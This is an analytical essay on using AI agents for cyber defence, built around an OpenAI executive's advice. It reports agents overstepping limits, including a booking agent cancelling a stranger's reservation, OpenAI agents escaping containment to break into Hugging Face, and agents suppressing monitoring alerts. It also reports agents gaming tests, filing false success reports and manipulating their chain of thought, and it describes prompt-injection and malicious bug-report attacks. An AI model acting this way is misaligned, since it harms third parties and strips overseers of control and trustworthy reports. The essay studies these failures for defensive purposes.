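Newer models resist prompt injection much better than older ones, but they differ a lot. Schneier (2026), in *Crypto-Gram*, quotes a comparison, apparently Anthropic's own, in which a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the rates rose to 2.0% and 20.0%. For GPT-5.6 Luna, another version of OpenAI's model, the 15-attempt rate was 43.9%. An attacker who can write to a log just by visiting a website can easily make more than 15 attempts.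 Schneier thinks prompt injection can't be prevented in general, although developers are getting better at blocking particular kinds.

A company therefore has to assume an attack will sometimes work, and limit what a hijacked agent can do. In 2026, MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attackers' techniques, added an entry for planted instructions that make a company's agent send data out. Lupa.cz's *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* ("Your company chatbot may be working for hackers") points out that the damage depends on the agent's permissions. Read-only access, which Brockman recommends at the start, stops an agent from changing anything. But an agent that can read passwords and reach the internet can still leak them, so the company also needs to restrict the agent's outside connections.

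Defenders can use prompt injection too. Researchers at the security company Tracebit stored passwords alongside a request for something an AI model's safeguards forbid, such as instructions for making anthrax. Schneier reports that this often made an attacking agent shut down. The technique doesn't work on models without safeguards, and attackers can easily get such models. Attackers could presumably also put the same text in their malware to make a defender's agent refuse to analyze it.

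### Bug reports that ask for a bad repair

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) warn in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that attackers could slip new vulnerabilities past overworked maintainers by submitting malicious patches. They add that automated defenses detect only about 62% of such attacks. That figure comes from an experiment on a slightly different attack, in which the attacker submits a bug report and the project's own AI writes the malicious patch.

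In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025) generated 51 malicious bug reports for copies of five well-known open-source projects. Some complained that an earlier security fix had broken something and asked for its removal. Others asked for code that would leak secrets, and 13 were meant only to waste time. An AI repair agent using Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a patch for every report, and 46 of the patches (90%) did what the attacker wanted.

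| Defense | Malicious reports or patches flagged, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Best single filter on incoming reports | 24 (47%) |
| All the filters together | 32 (about 62%) |
| The project's own tests | 12 (24%) |
| AI review of the finished patch | 30 (58%) |
| All the filters plus AI review | 37 (73%) |

The 62% is therefore the share of malicious reports that at least one filter flagged before the agent started work. The filters did better on reports that could do real harm rather than just waste time, catching 29 of 38. But using every filter also means accepting all their false alarms, and one filter wrongly flagged 34 of about 100 genuine reports. AI review looks better in the table than it would in practice, because only one of its warnings was among the comments it marked as high-confidence.

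The best single filter flagged three of the genuine reports. If a project received 1,000 reports and ten were malicious, this filter would catch about five of the malicious ones and also flag about 30 genuine ones. A maintainer would have to look through about 35 reports to find five attacks, and would miss the other five.

Attackers also have a large cost advantage. Each malicious report cost about $0.0003 to generate, while the repair agent spent an average of $0.87 on each one. The repair agent's model is now well out of date, and a newer one might be more likely to reject a request to undo a security fix. But these reports look like ordinary work, so resistance to hidden commands may not help much.

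Przymus and colleagues recommend running repair agents in isolated environments and having people review the patches. Isolation matters because all ten reports aimed at the testing system resulted in code that could have leaked secrets or run an attacker's commands there. Human review seems promising because the two experts who examined the malicious reports found that most looked plausible at first but were detectable on closer inspection. However, overworked maintainers may not have time to inspect reports that closely.

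### When the victim supplies the AI

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of the company's own AI tools. The FBI blames North Korea, which denies it.

The hackers had been preparing for months. In June, a Binance engineer who wanted an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the hackers had already learned who worked on its digital wallets. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and a coding assignment that contained malware. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* reports that Binance's security software didn't detect the malware.

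On October 20, the hackers used that engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take over two more engineers' computers, one of which had permission to deploy new software on Binance's systems. Nine days later, the hackers used stolen credentials to deploy a program that started the theft, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026).

It isn't clear how the hackers used the AI tool. ITPro writes that they exploited a flaw in it, but Binance's phrase is "compromised internal AI tooling". HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* notes that the company hasn't identified the tool or explained how it gave the hackers control. They may have used prompt injection, a stolen login or an ordinary software flaw. Binance also hasn't said that the tool did security work.

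Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the Binance attack was new in that the victim, rather than the attacker, supplied the AI. The rest of the attack didn't need a language model, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*. It relied on an infected installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permission to deploy software.

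Segal is right to worry about companies' own tools, but attackers were already exploiting such tools more than a year earlier. In August 2025, attackers published poisoned versions of Nx, a tool that developers use to build software. The malware, known as s1ngularity, checked whether the victim's computer had AI coding tools such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. If so, it ran them with settings that stopped them from asking for permission, and told them to search for files that might contain passwords or cryptocurrency wallets.

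Better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't necessarily have stopped s1ngularity, because the malware was already running on the computer and could instruct the AI tools just as their owner would. Least privilege would have helped more. If an AI tool runs under its own account and can open only the project it is working on, malware can't use it to search everything else.

The same precaution matters even more for a security agent, which may need to see the whole company. One way is to divide the work among several agents, so that the one that reads logs can't deploy software and the one that writes patches can't see customers' data. Binance, which lost billions partly through its own AI tool, has tightened its controls on devices since the theft, but The Block reports that it has also expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behavior.

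### Honest mistakes

Agents can write bad patches even when no attacker is influencing them, as Trail of Bits found when it reviewed open-source fixes. Independent retesting catches patches that fail to stop the original attack, but it is worse at finding side effects that nobody thought to test for, so some bad fixes may go unnoticed despite OpenAI's low rollback rate.

AI reviewers also miss flaws. The Canadian company Coinkite used AI tools to check the software in its Coldcard devices, which store the keys to people's bitcoin. The tools missed a critical flaw in how parts of the software worked together, and attackers used it to steal more than $100 million, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026). People miss flaws like this too, but AI reviews are so cheap and quick that a company may skip its other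 checks after a clean report.

Wrongly closed alerts are harder to notice than bad patches. Suppose an agent closes 10,000 alerts in a month, and one of them was a real break-in. The agent was right 99.99% of the time but missed the break-in. A manager who checks 200 of the closed alerts at random has only a 2% chance of picking that one. The company would learn more by staging harmless attacks and counting how many the agent reports. Brockman's rule that agents should close only narrowly defined kinds of false alarm also helps, because it makes them less likely to close a real attack by mistake.

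A defensive action can do as much damage as an attack. The defending agents in *Cybersecurity AI* often disrupted the services they were protecting. The best-known case outside a test is from July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. No AI agent was involved, but a defensive agent with similar access could make a similar mistake, so it should test each change on a few machines before applying it to the rest.

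### Cheating, and leaving it to somebody else

Sometimes an agent pursues its task in a way its owner wouldn't accept. Schneier describes an Australian man who asked his AI agent to book gym classes. The agent found that the booking system let anyone cancel other people's reservations. It tested this on the person at the top of a waiting list, who lost their place.

A security agent constantly has to test whether suspected flaws are real, and the quickest way may be to try them on a real customer. Partly for this reason, OpenAI's agents work on disposable copies of its services. The Hugging Face incident showed that the isolation around such agents has to withstand their own attempts to get out.

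How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published results from 25 test scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google makes both Gemini models, but one cheated almost eight times as often as the other, so a company can't judge a model by its maker.

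These rates don't carry over directly to security work, because they depend on how tempting and easy it is to cheat in each scenario. But security work offers similar temptations. An agent that has to make a failing security test pass can weaken the test instead of repairing the flaw. In the Linux search, some of OpenAI's agents similarly reported success with flaws they hadn't been assigned, so OpenAI added an independent check.

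Adding more agents doesn't automatically provide such a check. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) examines why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

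Naming one agent as the safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help.

The software tasks are fairly close to writing patches but less like responding to a live attack, where somebody is trying to mislead the agents. Still, a process like the Defense Factory seems prone to this problem because it passes each flaw through several stages. The agent that finds a flaw might check it less carefully because another agent will validate it later. Repeating the attack on the patched software is a better safeguard than asking a second agent's opinion, because it directly tests whether the attack still works.

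### Speed or approval?

Brockman wants people to review consequential changes. But OpenAI warns that fleets of agents can exploit weaknesses "long before a human-in-the-loop security response" can find and patch them. If both are right, human approval could make a defense safer but too slow to stop these attacks.

For most patches, a day of review adds little delay because organizations usually take weeks to install them anyway. The number of patches is a bigger problem. If agents write 120 patches and each takes two hours to check, one engineer needs six full working weeks to review them all. In the meantime, an agent could put a temporary block in front of the vulnerable system, which is easier to undo than a bad patch.

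During an attack, waiting for a person can add to the damage, but an agent that acts alone may be responding to a false alarm. Whether it should act alone depends on the probability *p* that the alarm is real, the damage *G* avoided by acting now instead of waiting, and the cost *C* of acting on a false alarm. Acting immediately is better on average when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *G*). This example uses invented costs and assumes that *G* is $50,000.

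| Action | Cost if the alarm is false | Act immediately if the alarm is at least this likely to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect one laptop | $500 | 1% |
| Lock an administrator's account | $5,000 | 9% |
| Shut down online payments | $200,000 | 80% |

An agent can reasonably disconnect a laptop on a weak suspicion, while a person should usually decide whether to shut down payments. But an attacker who knows this rule could fake alarms on every laptop, and the agent would shut down the office by disconnecting them all. Limiting how many machines the agent can disconnect in an hour would prevent that.

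The Binance theft shows why a company should let machines stop money quickly but require people to release it. The hackers reportedly moved most of the money within about 20 minutes, according to KBC's *AI could increase cyber-heists, experts warn*. A freeze that took a person half an hour to approve would have come too late to save most of it. But a delay before large transfers left Binance could have given people time to notice the theft. Agnes Aistleitner, an investor quoted by KBC, suggests extra verification for such transfers.

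Approval also has to come from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. The security consultant Christian Haschek told KBC that one compromised laptop seems to have been enough to let the hackers use Binance's system for authorizing transactions. If an agent's request for approval goes to a computer that hackers have taken over, they can approve it themselves.

The person also has to think before approving. Happe and colleagues worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over one's own judgment. But in research that Schneier describes, 2,015 Israeli military personnel tended to distrust an AI system's recommendations about targets, especially when many bystanders might be harmed. They considered the recommendations more thoughtfully when the system explained them. A security analyst who approves 200 routine requests a day may well be less careful than a soldier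 deciding whether to fire, but explanations could help the analyst too. A request to shut down a server should include the evidence of an attack and a list of what will stop working.

Small organizations have the hardest choice. A hospital with three IT staff probably has nobody awake at 2 a.m. to approve an agent's actions, so the agent must either act alone or wait until morning. It could reasonably disconnect a computer in the billing office without asking, but not a patient monitor in intensive care.

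## Does OpenAI's interest weaken the argument, and what else is proposed?

OpenAI makes money if companies follow Brockman's advice. Its models make attacks easier, its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it sells tools for defending against such agents. It is also preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. It announced a confidential filing for the offering on June 9, about two months before the essay, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that by December 1 OpenAI expected to list its shares in the first half of 2027 and was seeking up to $20 billion from investors in the meantime. In September it had wanted $30 billion, but investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

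Brockman has a personal stake too. In July he took over the work of Fidji Simo, who had run OpenAI's applications business. The Next Web, citing CNBC, reports that this put him in charge of the company's most important and profitable projects.

### What the critics say

The Polish technology magazine iMagazine covered the essay in *Najpierw wywołać pożar, potem sprzedać gaśnicę* ("First start a fire, then sell the fire extinguisher", 2026), which accuses Brockman of presenting OpenAI's paid tools as the only rescue and of campaigning against open models.

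Neither accusation fits the essay. Brockman tells readers that there are "plenty of competitors" to consider, though he doesn't name any. Only two of his ten steps mention an OpenAI product, and for one of those he also accepts another company's tool. In the other, he does send companies to OpenAI, telling them to apply for Trusted Access before they need to investigate a break-in. He warns that open-weight models will help attackers, but he doesn't ask anyone to restrict them.

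Other critics responded to the open letter of August 27. In CPO Magazine's *“Limited Window” to Harden Cyber Defense Against AI Requires a Collective Effort*, Jake Williams of IANS Research accuses the AI companies of changing the story from "we screwed up" to the claim that AI-powered break-ins are inevitable. The letter does leave out the Hugging Face incident, which better containment might have prevented. But greater care at OpenAI would not have stopped the criminals who used ARTEX with cheap Chinese models.

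Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the company Xcape, thinks the letter has a bit of "industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry's solution". He wants the signatories to contribute substantial money of their own. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, asks why companies that make billions from security don't give free services to towns that can't afford them.

OpenAI's $1 billion program answers part of this complaint, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it values the subsidized access to its products. If it uses list prices, and each dollar of access costs it 40 cents to provide (an invented figure), $1 billion of access would cost it $400 million. Some of the organizations will presumably become paying customers when the subsidy ends.

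OpenAI also offers some help for free. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with technical help. It has also committed $17 million in credits and direct support to open-source security. When that support leads to a fix in Linux, the fix also protects people who will never buy anything from OpenAI.

Soon after the letter appeared, the security blog flyingpenguin verified 108 of its signatories and found many security vendors but no hospital, water utility or government. This count may be out of date, because the list later grew to more than 150 organizations, and CPO Magazine mentions energy companies among them. The blog also promotes an open-source alternative to the AI companies' access programs.

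Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed too, and they had no reason to help OpenAI win customers. But they also benefit when companies buy more AI, so their signatures are weak evidence that the advice is sound.

Support for Brockman's argument carries more weight when it comes from a critic of OpenAI. About two weeks before Brockman's essay, Schneier (2026) called the July incident "a major security failure that the company has turned into a PR opportunity" in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*. He still concluded that, without an international agreement on AI regulation, "we need the best AI on the defense".

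### Where the motive matters

OpenAI's interest in selling AI doesn't matter for claims about security weaknesses that readers can check themselves. It matters much more for claims about how well a product works that rest on the company's own tests.

Brockman's claim that open-weight models are only months behind can be checked against measurements made by the UK and US governments' own testers. OpenAI's figures for its Defense Factory may be accurate, but OpenAI chose what to measure and which results to publish.

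A company can mislead people this way without lying. If a tool works well in three of ten trials and its maker publishes a detailed account of one of the three, the account could be entirely true and readers would still expect too much of the tool. Ramp's 100 fixes in six days may be typical of what OpenAI's customers achieve, or they may be the best result OpenAI had.

People usually give more credit to statements that hurt the speaker. Brockman's admission that OpenAI underestimated its models partly hurts the company, but it also advertises the models to security teams as better at hacking than OpenAI had thought. OpenAI's concession that it could have responded earlier to warning signs seems more damaging.

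Many of the experts have something to sell too. In *The Hugging Face incident exposes the wrong AI security debate*, Kramer (2026) argues that specialist security companies should control what AI agents can do, because the team that builds a product is rarely the best one to secure it. Kramer runs such a company, Cato Networks. Ignoring everyone with a financial interest would exclude much of the available expertise, so it makes more sense to ask which of their claims others have checked.

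### The preparedness team

The Next Web (TNW) treated the breakup of OpenAI's preparedness team as fact in its coverage of the essay, but the claim came from the Financial Times, and OpenAI denies it. An update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI says its research leaders for cybersecurity and other risks report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for cyber risk.

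The reorganization can't have caused the mistake that Brockman admitted, because the agents broke into Hugging Face before the reported closure.

The new arrangement could still make the next mistake more or less likely. TNW points out that under the old one, outsiders knew which team was responsible for judging a model too dangerous. But risk specialists who work beside the engineers may notice problems sooner. OpenAI did slow its next model in early August, after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached what the company calls a critical threshold.

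### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it tests its models. His office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

California is suing OpenAI on two legal claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI violated its Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. It also alleges that the unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

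Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these were attacks on outsiders, but the complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000. That is trivial for a company of this size, and the court order would matter much more.

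OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Other AI developers have reported similar but less damaging incidents. Those incidents don't show that OpenAI's testing was careful enough, though they might make the lawsuit seem unfair.

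No court has ruled on the claims. Separately, 15 states have demanded more transparency from OpenAI about the incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

The case is about OpenAI's conduct, and California could win it without weakening the argument that a hospital should use an AI agent to look for flaws. But one detail in the complaint is relevant to Brockman's advice. Bonta notes that, in early October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company that lets an agent sort its alerts should therefore keep a record of them that the agent can't change.

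### Basics first

The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. On June 22, eight weeks before Brockman's essay, the heads of their cybersecurity agencies published a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). It recommends five actions, which the agencies describe as "not new" but now urgent. Most have some counterpart in the essay.

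| The agencies' advice | What Brockman writes about it |
|---|---|
| Limit outside connections and isolate systems that don't need them | OpenAI isolates networks, but none of the ten steps tells others to |
| Install patches faster | Use agents to clear the backlog and write fixes |
| Deal with systems that no longer get support | He warns about "tech debt" but doesn't advise replacing old systems |
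| Tighten logins and permissions | OpenAI uses least privilege; other companies' agents should look for login and access mistakes |
| Prepare for break-ins | Rehearse attacks and get an AI investigation tool ready |

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies also tell defenders to use AI, because attackers already do. But they write that success "will not come from having the most tools" and depends on getting the basics right. Brockman agrees that the basics matter, so he and the agencies mainly disagree about what a company should do first.

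Homeland Security Newswire's *Spy Agencies Say AI Can Help Combat AI Cyber Risks* takes a firmer position, arguing that deploying AI before investing in the basics would be a mistake. It advises defenders to assume that attackers already have equally good AI, which would leave no defender's window. That assumption was too pessimistic in mid-2026, when open-weight models were still months behind, but it is sensible for a power station that will use the same equipment for 20 years.

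McFarlane wants governments to pay for basic security before they add AI to insecure infrastructure. His list starts with taking programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves, off the public internet. He also wants secure remote access, separated networks, backups and someone responsible for each system's security.

Measures like these work even against flaws that nobody has found. An agent that searches a pump controller's software can help fix only the flaws it finds, and an attacker may find another. But an attacker who can't reach the controller at all can't exploit any of its flaws.

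In October, for example, attackers compromised the refrigeration controllers at about 700 French supermarkets, according to Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window*, and in early November they hit more than 100 other sites in at least ten European countries. They set some controllers to extreme temperatures, and food was lost. There is no public evidence that AI was involved, and investigators haven't confirmed how the attackers got in. France's incident-response agency advised owners to take the control pages off the public internet. Paying an AI to search the controllers' code for obscure flaws would make little sense while those pages were still open to everyone.

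A small water utility with controllers exposed to the internet should probably disconnect them before doing anything else on Brockman's list. It could still use an AI agent to find them, and Brockman does tell companies to check internet-facing systems first. A bank that separated its networks years ago has much less reason to delay using AI to search for flaws.

### Protecting systems that haven't been repaired

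Eurasia Review argues that companies should put less effort into patching everything and more into containing attacks and recovering from them. In the PaperCut campaign, getting in was often not enough to do serious damage, and a firewall that filters web traffic stopped at least one attempt.

The article recommends that companies decide before an attack who may cut off access and which services must keep running. They can then restrict a vulnerable system within minutes and repair it later. Before reconnecting it, they should check that the attacker no longer has working passwords and hasn't changed any settings. At a supermarket, staff should also check the temperature inside the freezers, because the controller's display could be wrong.

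This approach needs a different measure of success. Suppose one hospital installs 95% of its critical patches within three months but leaves a vulnerable login page open to the internet for 40 of those days. Another installs only 80% but blocks its own vulnerable page within three hours. The first hospital has the better patching record, but the second was probably safer. Eurasia Review proposes measuring the time from a usable warning until the hospital confirms that the system is protected.

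OpenAI's published figures are mostly about findings and fixes, so they wouldn't measure this. The approach also has drawbacks. If a supermarket cuts off remote access, its contractor may not be able to repair a failing freezer overnight. But the approach fits well with the layered defenses that Brockman describes at OpenAI, and it lets companies act on flaws that have no patch yet.

### Slower development

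Brockman assumes more capable models will arrive and tells companies how to prepare. AI developers could also build those models more slowly. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls the need for defense against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but adds that "we must not let that become an excuse for recklessness".

Pachocki worries that OpenAI is getting worse at supervising its models. The company relies heavily on checking a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misbehavior. He writes that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. A smarter agent may therefore find more flaws for a security team but be harder to catch when it cheats.

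Pachocki thinks no AI company has solved these problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

Both leading companies have since paused some work. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to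 three days.

Pauses like these don't give defenders longer to use the models they already have, because other companies can keep developing open-weight models. If those models are six months behind and only the leading companies stop for six weeks, their lead shrinks to about four and a half months. It might shrink by less if open-weight developers learn from the closed models' answers. A pause can, however, give a company time to fix its containment before it tests something more dangerous, which might have prevented the July break-in.

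Schneier considers pauses, export controls and limits on who can use a model futile, because most apply in only one country and don't affect models that people run themselves. That seems too strong, since a restriction that delays attackers by two months helps organizations that need more than a month to install patches. But Schneier has good reason to doubt that governments will agree on global rules, and without such rules Pachocki's safety standards would bind only some developers.

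### Legal duties

Brockman asks companies to share their findings and fixes voluntarily, but the law could require more of them. California is trying to hold an AI developer responsible under existing law after an incident. Pachocki's safety standards would require developers to show that their models are safe enough before continuing.

The argument for making software companies liable too is that they can otherwise save money by leaving customers to bear the losses from flaws. Suppose a company could spend $1 million on extra testing and prevent $10 million in losses spread across 20,000 customers. Without the tests, each customer would lose an average of $500, which is too little to justify a lawsuit, so the company saves money by skipping them. If it had to cover its customers' losses, it would do the testing.

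The EU has moved some way in this direction. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member countries have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law. People can claim compensation for certain kinds of harm from defective software, but organizations can't, so a hospital couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of a ransomware attack. It also exempts open-source software developed outside commercial activity. flyingpenguin points out that two other EU laws, NIS2 and DORA, already impose some of the reporting and repair duties the open letter asks for.

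Liability would give companies a financial reason to follow much of Brockman's advice, especially on checking new code before release. But it could discourage them from searching for flaws. A company whose agent lists 1,000 suspected flaws has a record of what it knew about and hadn't fixed, which a customer's lawyer could use against it. Its own lawyers might tell it to stop scanning, or at least to stop sharing the results. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting companies that report flaws promptly and fix them within a reasonable time.

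AI developers might respond to liability by refusing more security requests or approving fewer customers. Schneier thinks American companies already limit access to their best models partly because they fear the government will ban the models. If courts also made developers pay whenever a customer misused a model, small defenders would probably have even more trouble getting access.
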